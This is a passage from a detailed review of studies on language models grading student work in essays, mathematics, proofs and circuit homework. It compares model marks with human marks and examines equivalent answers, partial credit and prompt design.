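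Cardiff University (2026) announced the result by saying that generative AI "cannot replace humans when marking student work in Higher Education". That claim is broader than the evidence, which comes from two versions of ChatGPT that were already outdated when the paper appeared. Each essay also had only one human marker, so nobody knows how much a second marker would have disagreed with the first.

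Errors in human marks make the crowding look worse than it is. An essay with a mark of 80 is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so even a perfect grader would tend to give it less. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.47, the bottom of the range Corsi and colleagues cite, then essays that one marker put 10 marks apart would be about 4.7 marks apart on average under a perfect grader. The models in their study put such essays 2.5 to 3 marks apart, so human error probably explains some of the crowding but not all of it. Kay and colleagues can't make the same check because they have only one marker per essay.

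### What carries over to homework

Teachers who want to test a homework grader should first check whether people agree on the marks. Two markers will nearly always agree on whether a current is 3 amperes, but they may agree much less on a criterion such as "explains the method clearly". A low score for the grader on that criterion would then mean little. Two people could identify such criteria by independently marking the same sample of work before the model grades it.

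Average error can mislead for homework too, because homework marks often bunch near the top. In a class where everyone deserves 8, 9 or 10 out of 10, a grader that gives everyone a 9 is never wrong by more than a point, but its marks don't show which students need help. Similarly, showing a harsh grader marked examples may correct its average without making it better at telling good work from bad.

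The near-zero rank correlations found for essays do not carry over to the Durham examination questions, where the same five models reached 0.61 to 0.69 without any solution. The finding that extra guidance hardly helps does not carry over either. A full rubric did not improve the accuracy of any of the three models that Corsi and colleagues tested, but the correct solution cut the Durham committee's error on GCSE, A-level and textbook questions by about a third. An essay rubric describes quality in general terms, whereas a reference solution can supply a fact that the model lacks or has got wrong.

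The usual repair for essay scores, converting them to the human scale, is also less useful for homework. It can correct a grader that is too harsh with everyone. It can't help a student who lost 4 points because the grader did not recognise a valid method, since another student with the same total may have lost those points for a real mistake. On the other hand, a teacher can usually find out who is right by working through the problem, and can then correct the human reference mark if that was the one at fault. (How many points a partly correct solution deserves is harder to settle.)

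Questions that ask for a written explanation fall between the two tasks, and marking them against separate, narrow criteria may help. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 German responses to economics and medical tasks, which two to five people had scored on 103 criteria in total. Replacing one of the people with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement among the markers on 91 of the criteria. The researchers had tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so a teacher who must choose one in advance should expect weaker agreement. Separate criteria do not guarantee better marking. In the Cardiff study, the models' marks were further from the human marks on broad criteria such as "Content" and "Organisation" than on the essay as a whole. For a homework question that asks why a lamp dims, "says that the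 resistance rises" is probably a safer criterion than "quality of explanation".

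## What mathematics grading shares with homework grading

Grading mathematics can mean checking a final answer, finding the faulty step in the working, or judging a proof. Physics and engineering homework usually needs the answer and the working checked, and seldom contains a proof. A grader can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which tests models on olympiad problems, uses separate automatic graders for answers and proofs. It describes the answer grader's job as mainly format matching, but relies on human experts for its main results on proofs.

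### Checking a final answer

Ordinary software can do much of this work without a language model. A computer algebra system, which manipulates symbols by exact rules, can subtract the student's expression from the reference answer and test whether the difference simplifies to zero. For numerical answers, a program can convert the units and allow a small tolerance.

In *CircuitReason-1k*, Yang, An and colleagues (2026) wrote rules of this kind for a benchmark of 1,000 textbook circuit problems. The rules covered 585 of the problems, and a panel of language models judged the rest. The rules and two language-model checks all agreed on 398 of 420 decisions. The researchers re-examined the other 22 and found the rules were right every time. Where a teacher can write such rules, they are probably the safer choice.

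Rules need an answer in a predictable form, though, and students may write theirs anywhere on the page. In a 2025 experiment, researchers tested whether language models could grade such answers. Six older models had written 18,000 worked answers to 20 college-algebra questions, and people had marked each one right or wrong. Three OpenAI models then compared each worked answer with the correct result and judged whether they matched. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the human verdict on 94.42% of answers. Taking its most common verdict from ten runs raised this only to 94.47%, so most of its errors were not random.

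The published percentages imply that it accepted about 630 wrong answers and rejected about 365 right ones. The errors were concentrated in a few questions. On one, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the human markers on 90% of answers but accepted 88 of the 94 they had marked wrong. The other two models did almost the same. Either all three models missed the same kind of error, or the human markers applied a requirement missing from the answer key.

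The prompt asked only about the answer, so a correct result reached by faulty working could pass.

### Finding the faulty step

A computer algebra system can test whether each line of algebra is equivalent to the one before, or differentiate a student's integral to check whether the result matches the original function. But it needs an accurate transcription of every line, and students skip steps, start side calculations and cross things out. It also can't distinguish a slip of the pen from a misunderstanding.

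Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, tested a language model on grading handwritten work in two calculus courses at the University of California, Irvine. The main evaluation used spring 2025 quizzes from nearly 800 students. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the handwriting and did most of the grading, using a reference solution and two rubrics. One rubric was a fixed list of steps and points, and the other was flexible, meant to credit unusual but valid methods. The software graded each quiz separately with both rubrics and kept the higher mark. The teaching assistants' marks remained official.

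The software's marks averaged 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants' on 3,945 answers, even though it always kept the higher of the two marks it gave each answer. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of its marks were within one point of theirs. One point is a large gap on the example questions that Yu and colleagues print, which are worth only 3 or 4 points.

The review of the feedback is more informative. More than twenty reviewers, from high-school to graduate students, checked the software's evaluations of 3,851 answers. They rated 79.79% fully correct, 9.55% acceptable and 10.67% incorrect. Some errors came from misread handwriting. In others, the software penalised a valid method that the rubric did not list, or gave credit for familiar-looking steps that contained incorrect reasoning.

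These figures may overstate the software's performance, since the reviewers judged its output by its own rubrics. They also combine correct and incorrect student work, so they don't show how often the software found the faulty step when there was one.

### Judging a proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can check every inference in a proof, but only if the proof is written in a formal language. Students write in ordinary words and symbols, so a person or a model must translate their work first. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) calls automatic translation brittle. Even a much better translator could fill a gap that the student had left, and Lean would then accept a proof that the student did not write. A grader must also still decide how much credit an incomplete proof deserves.

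Ma and colleagues therefore tested language models as graders of ordinary written proofs. They took 145 problems from six mathematics competitions and had three models write a proof of each, 435 in all. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then marked them with different combinations of a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows the mean absolute error in points.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
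|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme alone helped every model more than the reference solution alone. Adding the reference to the scheme helped only o3 and made the other five models slightly or clearly worse. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and each scheme already contained the main steps, the points for each, and the deductions for common gaps. The results therefore don't show that the reference was useless.

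The experts had used the same schemes, so the gain came partly from sharing their decisions about points, and not only from understanding the proofs better. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its agreement with the experts fell. A teacher who wants a model to follow the course's own standards would consider this dependence on the scheme a benefit.

Without either aid, o3 overscored the weakest proofs, which the experts had scored from 0 to 2, by about 1.7 points on average. This resembles the Durham physics results, where a correct solution helped the models grade faulty answers but not perfect ones. For homework with a numerical answer, a reference solution alone probably helps more than it did for these proofs.

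Models are often too generous when they grade proofs written by other models. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model graders with human experts on proofs for 272 university-level problems. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found the opposite problem with real students' proofs. The study used 30 submissions to a five-part proof question from an undergraduate computer science course. For solution quality, o3-mini chose the same rubric item as a graduate teaching assistant 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. On the last part, the figures were 33% and 93%. The model often found real mistakes but deducted more marks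 for them than the assistants did. It also deducted marks for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's.

The difference may come from how models and students write. Models tend to write polished proofs that spell out each step, which could hide a serious error, while students write tersely for a reader who knows the course. But the studies also used different graders, problems and rubrics, and none tested this explanation.

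### Newer models on a university examination

Sapkota and Murshed studied how six models from 2026 graded real students' answers to open-ended questions in a discrete mathematics examination. The models marked 28 submissions, first with a strict prompt that required complete justification. The researchers found this prompt too harsh and added a liberal one that gave credit for valid ideas even when the notation or presentation was poor.

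The liberal prompt reduced the average error per question for all six models. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking had the lowest error, 1.87 points, on questions where the human marks spanned between about 4 and 10 points. Over the whole examination, the smallest average error was 8 points, where human totals spanned about 30. Averaged across the questions, no model matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of answers.

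Smaller errors did not always mean a better ranking of students. With the liberal prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the total fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. The sample is small, and Sapkota and Murshed chose the liberal prompt after seeing results from the first prompt, so another examination might show a smaller gain.

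These models are much stronger than GPT-4.1-mini, which agreed with people on 94% of the algebra answers. The examination results look worse mainly because awarding points for partial reasoning is harder than checking whether an answer matches. Some of the disagreement may also come from the human marks, since the study had only one set of them.

### Whether engineering homework is harder

Chen and colleagues argued that circuit analysis is hard for language models because it combines diagrams, mathematics and specialist knowledge. They were writing about models from 2024, and all three parts of their argument have since weakened. But most of the newer evidence comes from models solving problems, and a model that can solve a problem may still grade answers to it badly.

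Diagrams are now less of a barrier for language models than they were. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits, with drawings where needed. The best score rose from 28.83% for models available in May 2024 to 98.33% in November 2026. The best model tested on the textbook problems collected by Yang and colleagues, all of which depend on a figure, scored 84.8%.

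The Razavi-Bench scores also reflect specialist knowledge, and they vary widely between models. One question shows a circuit that looks like a cascode, a standard two-transistor arrangement, but has one transistor of a different type and works differently. Models averaged 23.1% on this question, although the strongest got it right every time. Among models released since July 2026, the cheapest had a median score of about 65% on the whole benchmark, and the most expensive about 90%. A course with thousands of answers to mark may well choose a cheap model, as the Irvine project did.

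Models also seem to make fewer mathematical errors than they used to. *CircuChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tested models on circuits described entirely in text, with rules for the direction of currents and the method to use. GPT-5 completed 66 of the 100 tasks correctly. It also classified the failures, and it labelled all 34 of its own as breaking a stated convention or using the wrong method, and none as a faulty equation or calculation. This result deserves some suspicion because GPT-5 was judging its own work. When another model checked 50 failures from across the study, it agreed on the broad type of error in 80% of cases.

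### What a mathematical check misses

However good the model is, some difficulties remain because a student's equations do not contain everything needed to judge them. Suppose a homework question reads only "Find *i* in the circuit below". The drawing shows a 10-volt source, a 2-kilohm resistor and a 3-kilohm resistor in a single loop, with the arrow for *i* pointing into the source's positive terminal. Current flows out of that terminal, against the arrow, so the correct answer is −2 milliamperes.

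| Student's working | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 = 5000*i*, so *i* = 0.002 A | The current has the wrong sign for the arrow in the drawing |
| 10 + 5*i* = 0, so *i* = −2 A | The resistances are in kilohms, so the result is in milliamperes |
| *R* = (2 × 3)/(2 + 3) = 1.2 kΩ, so *i* = −10/1.2 = −8.33 mA | The formula is for resistors in parallel, but these are in series |

The arithmetic is correct in all three solutions. A computer algebra system that checked only whether each step followed from the last would find no error, and one that compared only the final numbers would also accept the second student's −2.

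A circuit simulator can check a solution to a circuit problem, because it calculates currents and voltages from a description of the components and their connections. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, used one to check solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together with a separate check of which way round the sources were, this raised the share of problems solved correctly from 79.52% to 97.59%. But the simulator depended on the model's reading of the drawing. If a model mistakes two resistors in series for two in parallel, the simulator calculates values for the wrong circuit. Most of the remaining failures came from misread circuits.

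Mistakes in handling units come mostly from weak models. In 2024, GPT-4o criticised a student for giving a power in watts rather than milliwatts, a conversion that ordinary software can do. It is up to the teacher whether to deduct a mark for a missing unit.

A grader has to know both the sign convention in the question and any that the student has adopted. The first student's answer would describe the current correctly if the student had drawn a new arrow pointing the other way. The grading prompt in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of handwritten circuit homework, tells the model not to deduct points when students make their own convention explicit.

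When a fact appears only in a figure, a better model is less likely to misread the drawing, but every grader needs the information in it.

Modelling assumptions are harder to check, since a student can choose the wrong equations and still solve them perfectly. One Razavi-Bench question asks for the resistance that a ring oscillator, a loop of switching elements, presents to its power supply. The oscillation changes the answer, but most models gave only the obvious formula, which treats the circuit as if it were at rest. In an introductory course, a teacher might accept that simplification or even have taught it, so the grader has to account for which assumptions the course allows.

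## Equivalent answers and alternative methods

A correct answer can look different from the reference. If the reference gives a current as 2 milliamperes and a student writes 0.002 amperes, the two are equal, and marking the student down is a false rejection. Many of the mistakes that Chen and colleagues published from their tests of GPT-4o were false rejections of answers in an unfamiliar form.

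Two answers count as the same if they describe the same quantity as precisely as the question requires. They can look different for four reasons:

- They are two ways of writing exactly the same value, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*.
- They differ only by rounding, such as 1/3 and 0.333.
- They use different units, such as 0.25 volts and 250 millivolts.
- They use different names for the same variables, such as *V* and *v* for one voltage.

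The teacher has to set a tolerance for rounding. If it is 1%, a grader should accept 0.333 for 1/3 and would only just accept 0.33, which is exactly 1% too low. The reference answer may also be less precise than the student's. In one circuit problem, the voltage at a certain moment is 5 + 5e^(−7.5), or about 5.003 volts. The official solution rounded this to 5, and GPT-4o told a student who had written 5.0027 that the value was inaccurate.

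Renaming variables is harmless only if the student does it consistently and the question doesn't specify the names. If the question's diagram labels one branch *i*₁ and another *i*₂, a student who swaps the labels has answered incorrectly.

A different method deserves full credit if every step is true of the problem, the steps lead to the answer, and the question did not ask for a particular method. In circuit analysis, for example, a student can often use either Kirchhoff's current law, which balances the currents at a junction, or Kirchhoff's voltage law, which adds up the voltages around a loop. These conditions don't depend on the final number, because a student can make a slip while using a valid method or reach the right answer by luck with an invalid one.

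Benchmarks that test how well models solve problems often don't grade the method. The grading prompt in *StudyBench* (2026), which covers physics and astronomy, allows for differences in units, rounding, algebraic form and sign conventions, and instructs the model to accept a matching answer "even if the reasoning was imperfect". That is reasonable for counting solved problems, but homework feedback also has to tell students whether their reasoning was sound.

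### GPT-4o's published mistakes

The table lists six correct answers that GPT-4o rejected, even though its prompt included instructions to ignore rounding, differences in notation, and whether an answer was a fraction or a decimal.

| Student's answer | Reference answer | Why they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4 cents | $0.264 | A dollar is 100 cents |
| −16/6 Ω | −8/3 Ω | Divide top and bottom by 2 |
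| √74 cos(8*t* − 9.462°) | 8.602 cos(8*t* − 9.462°) | √74 is 8.6023… |
| *i*₁ = 3 A, *i*₂ = 2 A | *i*₁ = −2 A, *i*₂ = −3 A | The student named the currents differently |
| 10⁸*v*ₛ = *v*″ + 3000*v*′ + 1.02 × 10⁸*v*ₐ | 10⁸*v*ₛ = 1.02 × 10⁸*v* + 3000*v*′ + *v*″ | The order of addition does not matter |
| −3 sin(2*t* + 30°) | 3 cos(2*t* + 120°) | A trigonometric identity |

Several of these rejections occurred even though the model had the relevant knowledge. In the first case, GPT-4o wrote that the student's answer was "26.4 cents (i.e., $0.264)" and that the correct cost was $0.264. It had done the conversion but still reported an error, which it attributed to the student confusing hours with seconds.

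Two of the cases are more complicated than the published notes suggest. Chen and colleagues explain the fourth case by saying that the student's *i*₁ and *i*₂ are swapped relative to the official solution. That accounts for the sizes of the currents but not their signs, so the student must also have measured both currents in the opposite direction. In the fifth, the student's last term contains *v*ₐ where the official equation has *v*. The equations match only if both symbols stand for the same voltage, which a grader would have to work out from the rest of the solution.

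GPT-4o also stopped too early when simplifying. One student's formula for an amplifier's output simplifies to (*R*₁ + *R*₃)(*V*₁ − *V*₂)/*R*₂ + (*V*₁ − *V*₂). Writing the last bracket as *R*₂(*V*₁ − *V*₂)/*R*₂ and adding gives (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃)(*V*₁ − *V*₂)/*R*₂, which is the official answer. GPT-4o reached the first form and marked it wrong because it looked different from the official answer.

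It was also inconsistent. It accepted 0.333 amperes for 1/3 from one student and rejected 0.33 from another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's output, although 0.33 is also less precise. It accepted the voltage law in place of the current law in one problem, but in another it described a valid use of the current law as potentially "confusing" because it differed from the approach usually taught. Llama 3 70B made different mistakes. It accepted the reordered equation and the amplifier formula, but its feedback to one student said a coefficient should be 2 × 10⁶, "not 2,000,000", although the two are equal.

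These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often, because Chen and colleagues did not count the mistakes by type.

### Why the sine and cosine answers are equal

The last row of the table needs an actual derivation. The rule for the cosine of a sum is

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

Let *A* be 2*t* + 30° and *B* be 90°. Their sum is 2*t* + 120°, so

cos(2*t* + 120°) = cos(2*t* + 30°) cos 90° − sin(2*t* + 30°) sin 90°.

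Since cos 90° is 0 and sin 90° is 1, the right-hand side is just −sin(2*t* + 30°). Multiplying both sides by 3 gives

3 cos(2*t* + 120°) = −3 sin(2*t* + 30°).

A grader could also test the answers with numbers, but one value of *t* isn't enough. At *t* = 0, both expressions equal −1.5, but so does −3 cos(2*t* + 60°), which is a different current. A second test a quarter of a cycle later, where 2*t* is 90°, is enough to tell them apart, because the two correct forms both give about −2.60 and the incorrect one gives about +2.60.

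GPT-4o rejected the answer even though it wrote out the conversion correctly in the same reply. It treated the cosine form as required. A teacher might want that form, but would have to say so in the question.

### The repair of November 2025

In their follow-up study, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent these mistakes without changing the model. They used four short prompts to check the final answer and arithmetic, completeness, method, and units, then combined the results into a summary for the student. Each prompt also described the circuit and named the intended method. They gave GPT-4o hints as well, such as to convert both answers to the same unit or put the terms of two equations in the same order before comparing them.

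They tested this on 87 student solutions, 39 on basic circuit quantities and 48 on resistor circuits. A report counted as correct only if GPT-4o judged every aspect of the solution accurately. The number of correct reports rose from 65 (74.71%) to 85 (97.70%), which is a large improvement for a change of prompt, even allowing for the small sample.

The 87 solutions almost certainly came from the same collection in which the researchers had found the mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a single collection for both studies. It contained 40 solutions from the textbook's first two chapters, and the new test used 39 from those chapters.

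The test also left out most of the mistakes in the table, because it covered only chapters 1 to 4. The answers with −16/6, √74, the reordered equation and the sine came from later chapters. The researchers tried the new prompts on those separately, in a set of 13 known mistakes, and counted 11 as fixed. That set did not include the renamed currents, for which they recommend that teachers specify the variable names in the question.

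Some of the hints contained the answers to this second test, such as that √74 is equivalent to 8.602, that 26.4 cents equals 0.264 dollars, and that sin(2*t* + 30°) equals −cos(2*t* + 120°). Success on those cases shows that GPT-4o could follow a hint, but not that it would recognise an equivalent pair it hadn't been given. The hint for −16/6 used a different example, the equivalence of 10/6 and 5/3, and the improvement there was much less convincing.

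The new reply to that student was "Double-check your division there, as it should simplify to a different fraction." The paper names only two replies that still fell short, about the cost in cents and the amplifier formula, so this one is among the 11 successes. A student told to recheck a division will reasonably conclude that it was wrong and look for an error that does not exist, even though −16/6 does simplify to −8/3.

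The reply about the cost was worse. After the repair, GPT-4o no longer wrongly rejected the answer over its units, and the researchers gave it partial credit for that. But it invented an error about the price. According to its feedback, the student had correctly found an energy use of 2.2 kilowatt-hours but had charged 12 cents per kilowatt-hour "instead of the given rate". The given rate must have been 12 cents, since 2.2 times 12 is 26.4 and the official cost is 26.4 cents.

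A third student had made a real mistake, and the new feedback was only that "the values used are incorrect based on the problem's given data". The researchers counted this as correct because it no longer required milliwatts. It did not identify which value was wrong, so it would be of little help to the student. The ratings therefore measure whether GPT-4o avoided particular errors, which is a lower standard than whether a student could use its feedback.

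It is also unclear which change raised the score, because Chen and colleagues did not test the separate prompts, the circuit descriptions and the hints one at a time. Some hints made the grading standard more lenient. In the prompt for the method, for example, they told GPT-4o that it did not need to check the details and could accept a method that was "generally correct". As with Llama 3 70B in the original benchmark, leniency could raise the score even if the model had become no better at judging methods.

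### A right answer from a wrong method

The most questionable hint was "If the final answer is correct, assume the method used was valid." It was meant to stop GPT-4o from criticising unfamiliar methods, and it should work. If the model follows it, no student with the right answer will lose credit for the method, but students whose method was wrong won't find out from the grading.

The loop circuit from the discussion of mathematics grading is an example of this danger. The arrow for *i* points against the actual current, so the correct equation is 10 + 5*i* = 0, with *i* in milliamperes, which gives *i* = −2.

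Suppose a student overlooks the arrow and writes 10 − 5*i* = 0. Its solution is +2, but the student also loses a sign while rearranging the equation and writes −2. The two errors cancel, so the final answer matches the reference. A grader that follows the hint will approve the method. The student will probably overlook the arrow again, without a second mistake to cancel the first.

GPT-4o might still catch the lost sign with the arithmetic prompt, since another hint told it to check signs carefully. But Chen and colleagues merged arithmetic with the final answer partly because a correct final answer often implies correct arithmetic, so both checks depend on the same number. If the grader found only the lost sign, it would tell the student that the equation gives +2, which is the wrong answer to the problem.

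This can happen in real homework. The solution described earlier, which made a false assumption about an amplifier's output, had correct final answers, and GPT-4o found the faulty equation using the original prompt. The new hint would have instructed it to accept the method. The test of 87 solutions could not show this problem for amplifiers, because amplifiers appear in chapter 6.

The hint also had few errors to prevent. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o's feedback on method was at least partly wrong for only 5 of the 103 solutions on the two introductory topics. Even if all five were false rejections of valid methods, the hint could have prevented only those five errors, and it removed the check on every solution with a correct answer. A narrower instruction would probably be better. It would tell the model not to criticise a method for differing from the reference, and to call it wrong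 only if a specific step is false. Chen and colleagues did not test such an instruction, and a model might still misjudge the step.

### Algebra software

Software that compares answers by exact rules could handle most of the pairs in the table, but it could not detect that a student had renamed two currents.

General-purpose checkers still reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on a language model's answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of the right answers. Typical errors were failing to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that were rejected only because of a space in a formula or a plus sign in front of infinity.

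The problem may be greater in science and engineering, where answers come in more forms. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, drawn from many subjects. A rule-based checker marked 22.2% correct, and a language model trained for the task marked 78.7% correct. The trained model was particularly helpful in physics and engineering. Gemini's mistakes affect both figures, but they could hardly explain a gap this wide.

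This seems to conflict with the circuit benchmark by Yang and colleagues, where rules were right in every disputed case that the researchers re-examined. This is probably because Yang and colleagues wrote their rules for particular problems, while the checkers above had to handle any problem they were given. If a teacher specifies the unit, tolerance and permitted forms for each question, the resulting rules should do better than a general-purpose checker. Precise wording in the question can also help, for instance "the current in milliamperes, to three significant figures".

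Software and a model can also share the work. The software is nearly always right when it accepts an answer, so the model needs to check only the rejected answers. Huang and colleagues found that this arrangement accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the software did alone, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right. They used small models, and a stronger one might recover more correct answers.

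### Lists of accepted alternatives

A teacher can also tell the grader in advance which other answers to accept. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,200 short answers by computer engineering students. Each answer was a typed computer command, and different commands can often do the same job. The researchers gave four models a rubric with accepted alternatives, common errors and the deductions for each.

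The rubric reduced the mean absolute error of every model. The error of Gemini 3.0 Pro, the most accurate model, fell from 0.144 to 0.100 points on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. Three instructors who marked the same answers differed from one another by only 0.028 points. The models had marked too harshly without the rubric, and their average marks rose towards the instructors' with it, as one would expect if they were rejecting fewer valid answers. But the rubric also contained the deductions, so the list of alternatives may account for only part of the improvement.

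Even with the rubric, the models still rejected some correct answers. Students sometimes chose their own name for a file and used it correctly in later answers, but the models marked those answers down because the name did not match the reference. This is the same problem as renamed variables, spread over several questions. No list could contain every name a student might choose, so the grader needs to see the student's earlier answers.

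### Newer models

Newer models are much better at recognising equivalent final answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports that when Gemini 2.5 Pro checked short answers to olympiad problems, its verdicts were nearly identical to those of human evaluators. This allowed the paper to include questions whose answers are awkward for algebra software to check.

A more flexible grader can accept more wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples in which OpenAI's o3 correctly accepted a family of solutions written with different symbols but also credited sets of answers that were only partly correct.

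The most recent evidence from students' work comes from a mathematics entrance examination held in Belgium in June 2026. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had two models grade 1,752 handwritten scripts in four subjects. The prompt told the models to accept valid alternative methods, and some rubric criteria named an alternative method. Both models' marks correlated least with the human marks in trigonometry, where a correct answer can take many forms. The correlation there was still 0.919 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a mean absolute error of 1.42 points out of 20. For GLM 5.3 Flash, a compact open model, it was 0.769, with an error of 2.56 points.

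Schaus and Ronval attribute the gap between the models partly to GLM's difficulty with equivalent forms. But GLM's trigonometry marks were 1.05 points too high on average, so rejecting valid answers cannot have been its main problem. GLM probably accepted too many wrong ones. Gemini's marks were 0.67 points too low. These marks are for whole scripts and also depend on reading the handwriting, so they don't show how often either model misjudged an equivalent answer.

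The difference between an equivalent answer and a wrong one can be small, as an example from the same study shows. Part of the problem requires solving cos²(2*x*) = 1/3. The correct solutions are *x* = ±½ arccos(√3/3) + *k*π/2 for every whole number *k*. The sample answer, which the researchers had generated to protect students' privacy, ended in *k*π instead of *k*π/2. It missed half of the solutions because it used only the positive square root. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the missing root, withheld the 2 points for that step and explained the mistake.

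## Partial credit and errors carried forward

Partly correct work is the hardest kind to mark, for people as well as for language models, because a reference solution shows the correct answer but not how many points a partly correct one should get. For example, a grader can use it to see that the power should be 16 watts, but not to decide whether a student who wrote 36 watts should lose one point or four.

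### One mistake, two possible marks

Suppose a question asks for the power in a 4-ohm resistor connected in series with a 2-ohm resistor and a 12-volt battery. The current is 12/(2 + 4) = 2 amperes, and the formula *P* = *i*²*R* gives 2² × 4 = 16 watts. One student overlooks the 2-ohm resistor and gets a current of 12/4 = 3 amperes, then uses the power formula correctly and gets 3² × 4 = 36 watts. The question has five criteria worth a point each.

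| Criterion | Student's work | Without follow-through | With follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation for the current includes both resistors | Leaves one out | 0 | 0 |
| Current is 2 A | 3 A | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses *P* = *i*²*R* | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Puts the right values into the formula | 3² × 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Power is 16 W | 36 W | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |

Follow-through credit is credit for later steps that are correct given an earlier mistake. The argument for giving it is that this student otherwise loses four of the five points for one mistake, despite clearly knowing how to calculate power. But 36 watts is still wrong, and a teacher may want the final answer to count for something. An early mistake can also make the rest of the problem easier. A student who wrongly found a current of zero would get the power that follows from it, also zero, without calculating anything.

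To award this credit, a grader has to recalculate the rest of the solution from the student's wrong value, not just compare it with the reference. Here 36 watts follows correctly from that value. If the student had forgotten to square the current and written 12 watts, that would be a second mistake. The teaching assistants in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had instructions to recheck later calculations this way, and they typically gave full credit if the student's strategy was right.

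Other courses have different rules. The rubric in *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025) usually gives 80% to 90% of the points for a minor slip in arithmetic, notation or sign, and up to 25% to 30% for a wrong method with some relevant steps. Overlooking a resistor does not clearly fit either category. The student above would get at least 4 points if it counted as a minor slip and at most 1.5 if it counted as a wrong method.

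A grader can also deduct points twice for the same mistake. Ma and colleagues found that their proof grader sometimes withheld the points for several steps because of a single flaw, then deducted more for a "major error". Some proofs with substantial progress ended up with 0 out of 7.

### How far human markers agree

In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors mark twenty handwritten exam answers about a stone thrown from a roof. The instructors marked the first ten with a holistic rubric, rating six skills from 0 to 3 across the whole answer. They marked the other ten with a checklist that gave points for particular steps in each part.

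The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the markers. It is 1 if the markers all give each answer the same mark, and close to 0 if a mark depends mostly on who gave it. For the three mid-level answers marked with the holistic rubric, it was only 0.28. The researchers did not report which three answers these were, but the following marks out of 18 give the same figure.

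| Answer | Instructor 1 | Instructor 2 | Instructor 3 | Instructor 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 4 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Student 6 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13.5 |
| Student 10 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 14.25 |

The variance of these marks has three parts: 1.67 from differences between the answers, 2.89 from some instructors being stricter than others, and 1.42 from everything else. Differences between the answers therefore account for 0.28 of the total variance of 5.97. Differences in strictness were the largest source of disagreement on these three answers. Three of the four instructors put the same answer last, but Instructor 4's marks were 4 points lower on average than Instructor 1's. Across all ten answers the gap was only 1.6 points, and Instructor 4 gave three of the other seven answers higher marks than Instructor 1 did.

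With the checklist, the coefficient for mid-level answers was 0.89. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, cite both figures as evidence that people also find partial credit difficult and that explicit conditions help. That is probably right, but the increase exaggerates how much the checklist helped. The checklist answers came from different students, and the coefficient rises when answers are further apart in quality, even if the markers disagree just as much. The instructors' marks were closer together than those in the table on eight of the ten checklist answers, and about as spread out on the other two.

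GPT-4o also marked the answers. When its prompt contained only the checklist, the mid-level coefficient for its marks and the instructors' combined was between 0.77 and 0.90. When the prompt also included one marked example, a perfect answer, the coefficient fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. Depending on the randomness setting, GPT-4o gave between 3 and 6 out of 20 to an answer that the instructors had given 14.5 on average, and between 12.5 and 15.75 to one they had given 6.75. A teacher who adds marked examples to a prompt should therefore include some partly correct ones.

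### The physics olympiad study

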